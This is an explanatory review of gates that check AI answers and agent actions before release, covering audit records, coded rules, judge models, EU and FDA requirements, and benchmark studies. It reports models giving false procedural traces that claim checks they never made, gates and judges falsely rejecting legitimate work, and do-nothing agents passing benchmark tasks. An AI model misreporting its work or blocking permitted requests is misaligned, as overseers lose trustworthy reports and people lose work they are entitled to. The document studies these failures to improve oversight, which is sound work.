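In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), an expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the model's outputs with red alerts. The panel rated about 92% of them safe and appropriate (49.4% definitely and 42.4% mostly), 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and the rest neutral.

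Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified. Even if that includes all 195 decisions that fully followed the advice, it leaves 521 unjustified decisions among the other 805. Doctors' stated reasons for overriding drug alerts may therefore make their decisions look better than an independent review would.

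These percentages may not apply to a gate that warns about a model's answer. A clinician who receives a red alert has already written a plan and may want to keep it, while a user may not be attached to a model's answer. The trial also can't show how much patients would have gained if clinicians had followed more of the advice. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

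### Review instead of automatic rejection

In *A Human-Governed Clinical Informatics Framework for Safe AI-Assisted Mental Health Counseling*, Yang and Ha (2026) propose that a flag lead to a structured review. A model's summary of a counselling session stays a draft until a clinician approves, edits or rejects it, or asks for a further assessment. If the summary leaves out a sign of suicide risk, the clinician must review it immediately and follow the local crisis procedure.

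The rules flagged 127 of 139 draft summaries (91%), so automatic rejection would have left only 12. Many flags were for problems an editor could fix, such as overly medical wording, which was flagged in 76 drafts. The rules flagged 8 drafts for possibly omitting self-harm or suicide. Nobody checked which flags were right, so the false-rejection and miss rates are unknown.

Review preserves the useful parts of a draft, but it doesn't save much work if nearly every draft needs it. If nine drafts out of ten are flagged, the clinician learns little about where to look first and may start to approve flagged drafts out of habit. Separating possible omissions of suicide risk from wording problems would give the clinician 8 urgent cases instead of 127 identical warnings. Yang and Ha have not yet tested the framework with clinicians, so the time each review takes and the number of errors it would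 catch are unknown.

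## What an auditor can reconstruct

A pharmacist who overrides a NoGo may be correcting the gate or repeating the error it caught. To find out which, an auditor needs to know what the gate checked, what it found and what people did next. These data make up the *audit record*.

### What the record must hold

An auditor replays a verdict by running the same checks on the same inputs and comparing the result with the original. A log entry such as "NoGo, 09:42" isn't enough for this. The gate has to store:

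- the question and the full answer, even if the gate withheld it
- every piece of evidence a check used, with its value, source and time
- the versions of the model, its instructions, the rules and the threshold
- the result of every check, including all the failures and not only the first
- the fallback, and when a person or system took over
- any override, with the person responsible and the reason.

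The operator needs the same record for a Go as for a NoGo, because the errors the gate missed are among the answers it released. The record for a NoGo needs to include the withheld text, because the Duke pilot showed that reviewers can't identify false rejections without it.

The record should contain each value itself, not just a link to it, because a laboratory may later correct a result and the auditor would then test the verdict against data the gate never used. Semantic entropy relies on random samples that would differ in a new run, so the gate has to save the original samples and how it grouped them. It also has to save a judge model's reply word for word, so that an auditor can check how the program turned that reply into a verdict, even if the judge would reply differently today.

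### A record of one false rejection

In this hypothetical record, a gate withholds correct advice about levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone.

| Field | Stored value |
|---|---|
| Question | Which dose should this patient take? |
| Answer | Levothyroxine 100 micrograms once daily; repeat the thyroid blood test in six weeks |
| Evidence | Thyroid blood test, hospital laboratory, 3 March, 08:10; drug list, version 12, maximum 0.2 mg a day |
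| Versions | Model 5.1, instructions 9, rules 31, threshold 4 |
| Doubt score | 0.12, threshold 0.40: passed |
| Dose rule | 100 is greater than 0.2: failed |
| Monitoring rule | The word "monitor" is missing: failed |
| Other rules | All 14 passed |
| Verdict | NoGo, 3 March, 09:42 |
| Fallback | On-call pharmacist opened the case at 10:15 |
| Override | Pharmacist approved the answer unchanged at 10:20; reason: unit error |

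The dose rule compared micrograms with milligrams, so it rejected a recommended dose of 0.1 mg, which is half the limit. Separately, the monitoring rule doesn't recognise a repeat blood test as monitoring. If the gate had stopped at the first failure, engineers might have corrected the units and then found that the same answer still got a NoGo. A more lenient threshold for the doubt score would not have helped, since the score had already passed.

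The false rejection delayed the advice by 38 minutes, and for 33 of those minutes nobody had opened the case. These times help the operator estimate the effect of a false rejection. The auditor can also search for other doses in micrograms that version 31 of the rules rejected.

The record shows that both rules misread the answer, but it doesn't prove that 100 micrograms was the right dose. The pharmacist's approval is evidence that it was, though a second clinician may still need to check the patient's history.

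### Repeatable, explained and right

A verdict is *repeatable* if the same inputs and versions always produce it. It is *explained* if the record gives a reason that a reviewer can check. It is *right* if it releases a correct answer or withholds a wrong one. A verdict can have any of these properties without the others.

| Verdict | Repeatable | Explained | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dose rule rejects the 100 micrograms | Yes | Yes | No |
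| An error predictor rejects a wrong answer and gives only a score of 0.83 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A judge model rejects an answer and names a real error, but approves the same answer on a second run | No | Yes | Yes |

A written reason may also differ from what determined the verdict. Wahi suspected that this happens when a judge gives a score first and its reasons afterwards. With a coded rule, the reason is the comparison the program made.

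### Replayable verdicts on investment advice

*Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz, 2026) presents an audit whose verdict anyone with the stored data can replay. A program turns a model's advice into orders for particular shares and applies eight tests before anyone considers the likely return. It checks, for example, whether the orders exceed the available cash or the advice cites a fact missing from the stored data. The audit scores advice offline, but a gate could use the same tests.

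In one example, a customer has $900 to invest and the broker charges $2.50 for each $1,000 or part of $1,000 in an order. A single order costs $2.50 in fees, while two orders of $450 cost $5. The program rejects the split and records the failure as a "fee-worsening split".

To make such verdicts repeatable, the program uses no random numbers, breaks ties by ticker symbol and counts fees in whole units so that small rounding differences can't change a verdict. The researchers also store a versioned list that assigns each share to an investment theme. A test of their reference program, which produces recommendations for comparison, runs the same input twice and requires the outputs to match byte for byte.

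Barbieri and colleagues store a record of each model reply that includes the prompt, the raw text, the orders extracted from it, the time and the reason the model stopped writing. They need the stop reason to identify replies that were cut off. Early on, a 500-token limit cut off one model's replies, and the software treated them as refusals to give advice. The researchers raised the limit and now flag any reply that is cut off.

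Recording the type of failure also helped the researchers find its cause. On 24 difficult scenarios, each run three times, GPT-5.5's advice was valid in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8's in 53%. GPT-5.5's failures were all arithmetic errors, while Opus 4.8's were mostly failures to give amounts, a difference that the verdicts alone don't show. When the researchers supplied the fee calculations, validity rose to 100% for GPT-5.5 and 99% for Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5's 29 or so invalid runs contained 47 violations, so a log of only the first violation in each run would have omitted about 18.

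Comparing the advice with an expert's choice would not have been enough for an audit. In a larger test with 120 scenarios, Barbieri and colleagues scripted an adviser to match the reference recommendations but split its orders. Its agreement with the reference was 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its advice was valid in 58% of runs. Advice that passes all eight tests can still recommend a bad investment, and the researchers do not claim that their audit predicts returns.

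### The argument for coded rules

The argument for preferring coded rules is that people affected by a verdict need a reason someone can check. An auditor can read a coded rule and repeat its comparison. A doubt score is only a number, and a judge model's stated reason may not be the real one. On this argument, a gate should use coded rules wherever it can.

This is a strong argument for requirements that code can express completely, such as a fee or a dose limit, but it is much weaker support for the claim that coded rules make better decisions, as Barbieri and colleagues' own software shows. Their reference program once split sums between $625 and $1,000 into two orders in a 60/40 ratio, paying $5 in fees instead of $2.50. It made the same mistake every time, so a replay would have confirmed its output. The researchers found the defect by trying amounts from $250 to $5,000 and comparing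 each fee with the lowest possible one. An auditor can replay a verdict to detect changes in a program or its data, but needs an independent standard to find a wrong rule.

A trained score may also perform better than the rules it would replace. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. The rules miss 30 errors and reject 45 correct answers, while the score misses 10 and rejects 90. With the earlier penalties of 100 for each missed error and 5 for each rejected correct answer, the total is 3,225 for the rules and 1,450 for the score. An operator who chose the rules for their better explanations would accept a total penalty 1,775 higher.

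Auditors can still recompute a score from stored inputs and use labelled cases to measure how often it is wrong, but they may not be able to explain why one patient's answer scored 0.83. A hospital that wants to know its monthly error rate may accept that, but a patient who complains about a single decision has good grounds to object. If a gate applies rules first and a score afterwards, auditors can fully explain some of its rejections, and its record should show which check caused each one.

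### When a template supplies the reason

The person who takes over a case needs a reason that helps resolve it. In *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026) of the Santander bank's AI laboratory tested whether coded gates lead to more useful reasons. They gave a Llama model 300 synthetic bank cases, each with a risk score, a score for the completeness of the file and up to five warning flags. The model could approve a case, approve it conditionally, escalate it, defer it or decline it. If it defers a case, a human reviewer needs to know what is missing.

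In the text-only version, the model reads a written policy and applies it. In the other, eight coded gates make some of the decisions instead. Seven act before the model answers, so they judge the case rather than an answer. The eighth replaces the model's decision if the completeness score is below 0.3. This version also checks the length and vocabulary of the model's arguments and changes how it selects among options, so the gates are not the only difference between the versions.

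The researchers used a checklist to score how specific each deferral was and how well it explained the problem. They counted a deferral as empty if either score was below 0.3 out of 1.

| Test | Empty deferrals, text only | Empty deferrals, coded gates | Accuracy, text only | Accuracy, coded gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cases | 27.3% | 7.4% | 42.2% | 90.9% |
| Information removed | 45.3% | 8.8% | 33.1% | 38.8% |
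| Cases near the cut-offs | 46.5% | 25.6% | 33.9% | 63.6% |

On the original cases, the difference in empty deferrals could be due to chance (*p* = 0.162), because the text-only version deferred few cases. The model also did not write better reasons with the gates in place. When a gate defers a case, a template fills in the relevant numbers, for example that completeness is 0.112 and the minimum is 0.15. The researchers gave every such text a perfect score without applying the checklist. About 41% of the deferrals that the model wrote itself in the gated version were empty. Since only 7.4% of all deferrals in that version were empty, templates must have supplied roughly four in five.

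The templates are still useful because a reviewer can do more with a deferral that identifies the missing number and its limit than with one that mentions only "the complexity of the situation". But the text a template produces is as clear for a bad decision as for a good one.

In the second test, the researchers lowered every completeness score and deleted one or two flags per case. The gated version's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 38.8%, but its reasons stayed informative. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González conclude that operators need to measure the quality of reasons separately from accuracy. That conclusion is sound, but the size of the drop in accuracy is hard to interpret. The researchers fixed the correct decisions before removing the information, so deferring a case because its file was now incomplete could count as an error. Average completeness also fell from 0.52 to roughly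 0.26, below the eighth gate's cut-off, so more of the reasons probably came from templates.

The third test moved many cases close to the gates' cut-offs. The gates then decided 53% of cases, up from 33%, but a quarter of the deferrals were empty. The difference in empty deferrals between the two versions could again be due to chance. A file with a completeness of 0.299 gets a precise template text, while a file at 0.301 may keep the model's own decision and reason. The template text is correct that 0.299 is below 0.3, but this doesn't show that 0.3 is a sensible limit.

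These gates also stop at the first match, which can mislead a reviewer. For example, a small payment might have a complete file, a risk score of 0.92, and flags for sanctions and money laundering. The first gate declines it and cites the sanctions flag. If the reviewer removes that flag as a mistake, another gate will still decline the payment because of the money-laundering flag.

The study used one older model and invented cases. Coded rules determined the correct decisions, which may have favoured the coded gates, so the gain in accuracy might be smaller in a working bank.

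### Giving a judge the model's account of its work

An operator who stores a model's account of its work may also want to give it to the judge model that checks the answer. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested the effect of such a *procedural trace*, which describes the steps the first model claims to have taken. Five judge models accepted or rejected restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. Half of the recommendations broke one of the customer's criteria, and the judges always had a review that revealed this. The most detailed trace included a claim that the model had checked the specific criterion in question, which was false for the wrong recommendations.

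Judges rejected 99.3% of wrong recommendations when they saw no trace and all of them when they saw the most detailed one. But when the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, the false-rejection rate rose from 39% to 60%. The trace made judges more inclined to reject recommendations in general, while their ability to tell correct ones from wrong ones stayed about the same.

Most of this increase came from three of the five models. Qwen's false-rejection rate rose from 58% to 96%, and the rates of two Claude Opus models rose by 8 and 11 percentage points. Qwen's stated confidence would not help an auditor find the mistakes, because it averaged 94.4 out of 100 for false rejections and 94.9 for correct acceptances.

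Naming the restaurant in each review reduced false rejections. In about 60% of the earlier false rejections, the judge's output stated that it was unclear which restaurant a review described, and this reason no longer appeared. With the most detailed trace, Qwen's false-rejection rate fell from 96% to 65%, still far above its 25% rate with named reviews and no trace.

Chen and colleagues calculate that, when reviews are anonymous and half the recommendations are wrong, adding a detailed trace is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least about 15 times as harmful as a false rejection. If only 10% of recommendations are wrong, the ratio rises to about 135.

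The judges could always see the evidence of an error, so the study does not show whether a trace would help or mislead them when that evidence is hidden. It also did not test human reviewers. Until there is better evidence, an operator can keep the trace for auditors and give the judge only the answer and clearly labelled evidence. Auditors should treat the trace as an unverified claim, since a model can describe a check it never made.

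### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, and Article 14 requires that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. But a log can record that a NoGo occurred at 09:42 without including the inputs and rule version an auditor needs to replay the decision.

Neither requirement applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets the following dates.

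| High-risk system | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness | 2 December 2027 |
| AI covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

For systems already in service on those dates, the requirements apply only if their design later changes significantly. Whether a system is covered may therefore depend on whether a new model version or a rewritten set of rules counts as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The amended Act also lets the EU's AI Office order companies under its supervision to keep the data and documents it considers necessary for checking compliance.

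American law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the Food and Drug Administration interprets this criterion. The current version dates from 29 January and is not binding.

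The FDA recommends that developers describe the intended users and patients, the data the software needs, how its algorithm works and how well it performed in validation studies. For each patient, the output should identify missing, corrupted or unexpected data. It should put the information that matters most to the decision first and avoid overloading the clinician. A full audit record would be too long to show the clinician, but the gate could extract a short explanation from it.

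The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the criterion, because the clinician may not have time to read even a good explanation. Such software remains a medical device under FDA oversight, as does software that advises patients instead of clinicians.

The guidance also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. Clinicians may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the system did not prompt them. A gate can cause the second error by withholding a correct warning. An auditor can trace that error to the gate only if the record contains the withheld text.

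## How gates are tested and what the tests have found

To find out how often a gate is wrong, an operator has to run it on many labelled answers from outside the calibration set and count both the answers it wrongly passes and those it wrongly blocks. The operator can use an audit record to explain a single verdict, but not to measure the error rate.

### What a sound test reports

Test reports should give a confidence interval for both mistake rates. In the 1,000-answer example, both rates were 10%. The 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 5.5% to 17%. The interval for the false-rejection rate is narrower, from about 8% to 12%, because the test contains nine times as many correct answers as wrong ones.

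A gate should also be tested against baselines. The next table compares the gate with three policies that do not assess the answers, again with a penalty of 100 for each missed error and 5 for each false rejection.

| Policy | Missed errors | False rejections | Coverage | Released-error rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 100 | 0 | 100% | 10% | 10,000 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 900 | 0% | undefined | 4,500 |
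| Reject 180 answers at random | 82 | 162 | 82% | 10% | 9,010 |
| The gate | 10 | 90 | 82% | 1.2% | 1,450 |

Rejecting every answer is the best policy if only missed errors count. It also costs less than having no gate, so beating "no gate" is a weak result. A gate with a cost of 6,000 would look like a large improvement over no gate, but the operator would do better to switch the model off.

Some benchmarks give credit to a system that does nothing. In tau-bench, a language model acts as a customer-service agent for an airline or a shop, and the scorer mainly checks whether the database is in the right state afterwards. In some tasks the agent should refuse the request, which leaves the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. A gate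 that blocked every change would get credit for the same tasks.

The user's final answer also depends on the fallback. A test can count an answer as *corrected* if the user would have received a wrong answer without the gate but ends up with a right one, and as *spoiled* if the user would have received a right answer but ends up without one. If a pharmacist takes over the 180 rejected cases and gets 90% of them right, the system corrects 81 answers and spoils 9, a net gain of 72. If nobody takes over, it corrects none and spoils 90, although it still keeps 90 wrong answers from users. The results should include both counts as well as the difference, because a small net gain can hide many spoiled answers, as with the policy controller that corrected 181 decisions and spoiled 137.

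### The risk–coverage curve

A gate with a doubt score has a different result at every threshold. To show them all, the tester sorts the labelled answers from lowest to highest doubt score, releases them one at a time, and plots the released-error rate against coverage after each release. The bell-curve gate from the discussion of costs has these points on its curve.

| Setting | Coverage | Released-error rate |
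|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 91% | 3.3% |
| Original | 82% | 1.2% |
| Cost rule | 76% | 0.7% |
| Strict | 63% | 0.3% |

A random score gives a flat curve at the base error rate, here 10%. With a perfect score, the curve stays at zero up to 90% coverage and then rises to 10%. Changing the threshold moves the gate along its curve, and a better score lowers the curve. The left end is the least reliable because it is calculated from few answers. If the answer with the lowest doubt score is wrong, the curve starts at 100%. A gate made only of hard rules has no threshold, so it gives a single point.

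Two gates are hard to compare if one releases more than the other. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested filters for harmful chat rather than decision support, but their comparison would work for any gate. They used Jev, the hosted decision model described earlier, to screen 720 harmful and 250 harmless prompts intended for a small Qwen model. Their simpler filter checks only the prompt. The other blocks the prompts with the highest scores and passes those with the lowest. For scores in between, it lets the model answer and then checks the answer.

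| Filter | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Prompt check, original threshold | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| With answer review, original thresholds | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Prompt check, new threshold | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| With answer review, new thresholds | 3.9% | 4.0% |

With a higher threshold, the prompt check alone refused 4.0% of harmless prompts, the same as the original version with answer review, and let fewer harmful prompts through. The lower refusal rate at the original settings therefore need not come from answer review. The version with answer review did slightly better after Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose new thresholds, but they chose them on the same prompts they scored. When they chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested on the rest, the best version of the more complex filter reviewed no answers. Both filters refused 14%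 of the harmless test prompts, although the limit during tuning was 10%.

The answer review blocked 13 of the 79 answers it checked at the original settings. One of the researchers read all 13 and upheld 7 of the blocks. The other 6 answers were harmless. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the share of justified blocks runs from about 29% to 77%. The researchers did not audit the 66 answers that passed the review, so its miss rate is unknown.

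### Gates on an agent's actions

Three other tests used tau2-bench, a later version of the benchmark with the do-nothing problem. Their gates check a proposed action, such as cancelling a booking, before it takes effect. If the gate misses an error, it allows a database change that violates the airline's or shop's policy, while a false rejection blocks a change the customer was entitled to.

*Reason Less, Verify More* reports a test of four coded gates on the 50 airline tasks, with five attempts per task. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. The 95% interval for the gain is 4 to 21 percentage points. A repeat with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same gain. Most of the gain came from tasks in which a gate blocked something.

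The researchers then checked each block against the task's correct solution. They included a fifth candidate rule, on basic-economy tickets, which was not in the main test. The last column shows how the success rate changed when they removed one rule from the set of five.

| Rule | Blocks | Correct blocks | Effect of removing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The booking must be eligible for cancellation | 161 | 161 | −2 points |
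| The agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | +3 points |
| Baggage changes must follow the allowance | 42 | 2 | +3 points |
| Basic-economy restrictions | 18 | 15 | +6 points |
| The number of passengers cannot change | 9 | 9 | +4 points |

Overall, 80% of the 320 blocks were correct, but the baggage rule was wrong 40 times out of 42. The success rate fell only when the cancellation rule was removed. Removing the passenger rule seemed to raise it, even though all of that rule's blocks were correct. A difference of a few points may be due to chance, but a correct block also doesn't complete the task. In one task, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five attempts.

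If one of these gates crashes, the software lets the action through. This avoids false rejections caused by faulty code, but any forbidden action that arrives during a crash becomes a missed error. A safety-critical gate should return NoGo when it crashes, and a test should include deliberate crashes to confirm that it does.

The researchers wrote the rules and tested them on the same 50 tasks, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. The gain also depends heavily on the choice of tasks, rising from 12.4 points to 30 on eight tasks selected for this type of failure. The lack of a do-nothing baseline is a serious omission, because the gated agent succeeds 42% of the time and doing nothing was enough for 38% of the tasks in the older version. The newer tasks include corrections, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Results with a stronger agent, GPT-5.2, are somewhat reassuring. The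 gates raised its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the interval for that gain starts at 0.4 points and the gates made three tasks worse.

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model draft the rules from the written policy. A program then repaired or discarded rules that could not work. One draft rule blocked every tool until the customer had been identified, including the tools that identify customers. The researchers tested the remaining rules with a Gemma model as the agent, running 456 simulated retail conversations without the gate and 456 with it.

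| Retail conversations | No gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Changes made to the database | 611 | 582 |
| Changes that broke the policy | 188 | 40 |
| Tasks passed | 239 | 229 |
| Tasks passed despite a violation | 52 | 11 |
| Tasks passed without a violation | 187 (41.0%) | 218 (47.8%) |

The last row shows *safe completion*, the share of conversations in which the agent passes the task and breaks none of the rules the researchers check. The gate slightly lowered success by the benchmark's own score, from 52.4% to 50.2%, but safe completion rose by 6.8 points because the benchmark had counted some conversations with violations as successes. Safe completion also guards against a gate that reduces violations by blocking all activity, since an inactive agent fails every task that needs a change.

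Most of this gain depends on how one reads the policy clause that requires the customer to confirm changes. If each change needs its own "yes", safe completion rises by 6.8 points. If one "yes" can cover several changes announced together, the gain is 0.7 points, which could easily be chance.

On the airline tasks, safe completion rose from 32.4% to 47.6%, and the gain holds under both readings. But here the gate also cut the number of changes the agent made from 353 to 116. With a Llama model as the agent, the gated agent made only 28 changes in 250 conversations, yet it passed 117 of those conversations, up from 57 without the gate. At least 89 of the passes therefore involved no change. Refusing was presumably right in those tasks, but the result doesn't show that the gated agent can carry out legitimate requests.

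Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, used a judge model instead of coded rules and compared four arrangements over 2,160 conversations.

| Arrangement | What happens when the judge objects |
|---|---|
| No gate | There is no judge |
| Checking | The system records the objection and the change goes ahead |
| Correcting | The agent redrafts up to twice, then the last draft goes ahead |
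| Blocking | After two failed redrafts, the system blocks the change and ends the conversation |

Only the blocking arrangement can return a NoGo. Without a gate, the agents made a forbidden change in 11.1% of conversations, and none of the arrangements reduced this significantly. Im paired each conversation without a gate with a blocking one on the same task. A conversation counted as a success if the agent made a change when the task required one and made none when it didn't. In 48 of the 540 pairs, only the conversation with blocking succeeded, and in 78, only the one without a gate did, a net loss of 30 successes with blocking. Many of these differences are probably random, because when Im ran 50 tasks twice without any gate, 7 succeeded only the first time and 7 only the second.

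The stored records show that the judge received only the first 800 characters of each message, a fault that could explain some of the losses. In one conversation, the order status began at character 950, so the judge rejected a legitimate change five times because it could not confirm the status. About 59% of the retail system's replies exceeded the limit, compared with 28% of the airline's. Im did not fix the fault and repeat the test, so the results give little indication of how well a judge with complete evidence would do.

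All three tests found a worse result in retail than in airline tasks.

| Test | Change in success, airline | Change in success, retail |
|---|---|---|
| *Reason Less, Verify More*, GPT-4o mini in the airline test | +12.4 points | −4.7 points |
| Yu and colleagues, Gemma | +8.4 points | −2.2 points |
| Im, blocking against no gate | −2.7 points | −9.2 points |

Success is defined differently in the last row, and only the first airline figure is clearly distinguishable from chance. But the direction of the results fits what is known about the tasks. In Im's test without a gate, forbidden changes occurred in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of retail ones. Many of the retail tools also enforce the shop's rules themselves, so a gate has less to prevent there but can still make false rejections.

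### Errors in the reference labels

Labeling errors limit how accurately a test can measure a gate's miss rate. Suppose reviewers in the 1,000-answer example mislabel 2% of the wrong answers and 2% of the correct ones. They label 116 answers as wrong, of which 98 are wrong and 18 are correct. A perfect gate releases those 18, so its measured miss rate is 18/116, or 16%. If the model makes only 20 errors per 1,000 answers, the same rate of mislabeling gives a perfect gate a measured miss rate of 50%. As models improve, testers therefore need more accurate labels as well as more of them.

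Label errors can also make a gate look better than it is, if the gate makes the same errors. Yu and colleagues counted violations with a separate set of handwritten rules. When they replayed the ungated airline conversations, the gate's rules flagged 228 changes and the handwritten rules flagged all of them too, so the gate seemed to make no false rejections. But both sets of rules prohibited every change to a basic-economy booking, although the policy lets these customers change cabin. The researchers checked a sample of refusals against the full policy, with the help of a judge model, and found four false rejections.

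An audit of the handwritten rules also changed the main retail result. It found three violations that the rules had missed, so the researchers added two rules. The measured share of changes that broke the policy then rose from 27.7% to 30.8% without the gate. With the gate, it rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, because the gate had no rule for these cases either. The gate's measured reduction in violations therefore fell from eightfold to 4.5-fold.

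People don't always agree on the right label. In Im's study, two annotators read 120 conversations and judged whether the agent had complied with the policy. They agreed on 65% at first and on 74% after clarifying the criterion. A rule that called every conversation compliant matched the final compliance labels about 69% of the time, and none of the four automatic evaluators in the main comparison did better.

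Im found that judge models, a cheap source of labels, make mistakes that depend heavily on the model and its instructions. In the human labels, 11 conversations had a forbidden change and 55 were entirely correct.

| Judge | Forbidden changes passed | Correct conversations failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, without the policy | 10 of 11 | 1 of 55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without the policy | 6 of 11 | 11 of 55 |
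| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy | 0 of 11 | 40 of 55 |

A tester who used the first judge's verdicts as labels would count nearly every forbidden change as correct. Once given the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change but also failed 73% of the correct conversations, so using it as a gate would be close to rejecting everything.

Labels can also record whether the model refused instead of whether its answer was harmful. Cognetti and Krishnamachari counted every answer to a harmful prompt as a filter failure unless the model refused, but when one of them read 40 such answers from the unfiltered model, 6 were harmless. Their software also recorded the model's answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties as a refusal.

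### Gates on advice and on a reviewer's changes

Shoaib, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIC*, come closest to testing a gate on decision support. A new revision of an aircraft's electrical design can contain many changes, and an engineer may ask about the effects of only one. A language model selects the changes the request refers to, and a program then traces which other parts those changes affect. The gate keeps a selected change only if the request contains text, such as a component's name, that appears in the record of that change and of no other change.

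The researchers pooled the selections of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Cases | Supported selections that were correct | Unsupported selections that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 96 ordinary requests and 24 that called for no selection | 274 of 286 | 0 of 297 |
| 48 hard requests | 71 of 73 | 31 of 130 |

On the 96 ordinary requests, the evidence requirement removes 297 wrong selections and no correct ones. That result reflects how the researchers wrote these requests. All of them contain identifying text, and simple text matching without a language model selected exactly the right changes for every one. Many of the hard requests describe a change indirectly, for example by what a wire connects. On the hard requests, the gate misses only 2 of 101 wrong selections but rejects 31 of 102 correct ones (30%). Testing with only the ordinary requests would not have revealed these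 false rejections.

The effect on the hard requests also differed by model. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model selects wrong changes or leaves out correct ones.

| Model | Correct among unsupported selections | F1 without the gate | F1 with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 11 of 24 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 11 of 45 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Mistral | 9 of 61 | 0.41 | 0.49 |

The gate raised the share of Qwen's selections that were correct from about 69% to 95%. But almost half of the selections it removed were correct, so the share of intended changes that Qwen found fell from about half to a third. F1 isn't enough to judge whether the gate is worthwhile, because it doesn't account for how much worse a wrong selection is than a lost correct one. If a wrong selection is 20 times as bad, the gate is worthwhile when more than 4.8% of the selections it rejects are wrong, and 54%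 of Qwen's rejected selections were wrong.

Twenty-four requests should have produced no report because they were too vague, contradicted themselves, or matched several changes or none. Llama and Mistral each produced a report for 20 of them, and Qwen for 10. A variant of the gate that withholds the whole report if no selection has support reduced these counts to 4 for each model, but it also lowered coverage of the answerable requests by 16 to 27 percentage points. All the remaining unsafe reports answered contradictory requests. Text matching can confirm that a request mentions a change, but it can't detect that another part of the request conflicts with it.

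Shoaib and colleagues invented the designs and requests, and no independent engineer checked how realistic they are. They wrote the hard requests after seeing where the gate had trouble, so the 30% shows that the problem exists but doesn't measure how common it would be in an engineering office.

In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) used a gate to limit when a reviewer model can replace another model's choice from seven policy options. The gate allows a replacement only if the reviewer's figures, which a program checks, show that the original choice breaks a fixed constraint and the new one satisfies it.

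In the first test, 96 of the original choices were correct and 96 broke the constraint. With a Qwen model as the reviewer, the gate blocked eight replacements that would have spoiled a correct choice and two that would have repaired a wrong one. This raised the number of correct outcomes from 180 to 186 of 192, though the 95% interval for the gain just reaches zero. The result also depends on half of the original choices being correct. At the same rates, the gate would do more harm than good if fewer than a fifth were correct.

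In a harder test, several options satisfied the constraint but only one was best, and the models made the original choices themselves. Ali compared the results with those obtained without review.

| Reviewer | Corrected and spoiled without the gate | Corrected and spoiled with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2 and 7 | 1 and 0 |
| Mistral | 6 and 4 | 0 and 0 |

The gate improved Qwen's result by six choices compared with ungated review. Removing the reviewer would have achieved five of those six, because the ungated reviewer did more harm than good. A test that compared only gated and ungated review would not show this. For Mistral, the gate blocked slightly more good than harm.

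### How far the results carry over

The three tests of gates on actions share the same airline tasks, so they are less independent than they look. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) warns that an agent can score well on the older tau-bench and still fail in live use if customers press it to break the policy more often than they do in the benchmark. Such pressure can make a coded gate more valuable. In one tau2-bench task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. The gated agents handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, and no ungated arrangement did so more than once.

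Results for actions apply best to decisions that a program can check against a database, such as whether a prescription exceeds a recorded limit. They apply much less to free-text advice, which may have no recorded right answer. Most of the agents and advisers in these tests were small or older models, so the gates' net benefit may be smaller with current models.

None of the six studies measured how a false rejection affects a patient or a plant. They count blocked actions or lost selections, and they weigh a delayed cancellation the same as any other failed task. No person took over the rejected cases, so the tests don't show how long a fallback takes or how often it gives the right answer. The studies with more realistic consequences, described earlier, didn't measure the real-world effects of false rejections by a gate on model answers either. The grid repairs took place in a simulation,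 and the randomised trial in Kenya followed patients but had no gate. The American trial of a drug-order block recorded delayed treatment, but that block checked doctors' orders instead of a model's answers.

Operators can look for false rejections before a gate affects anyone by replaying its rules on past cases. Yu and colleagues did this with rules for a telephone company and found one that would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests that agents had sent in successful conversations. But a replay can't show what people would have done after the refusal, or how the delay would have harmed them. Measuring those effects requires a live comparison in which only some cases go through the gate, with follow-up of people from whom the gate withheld correct advice.
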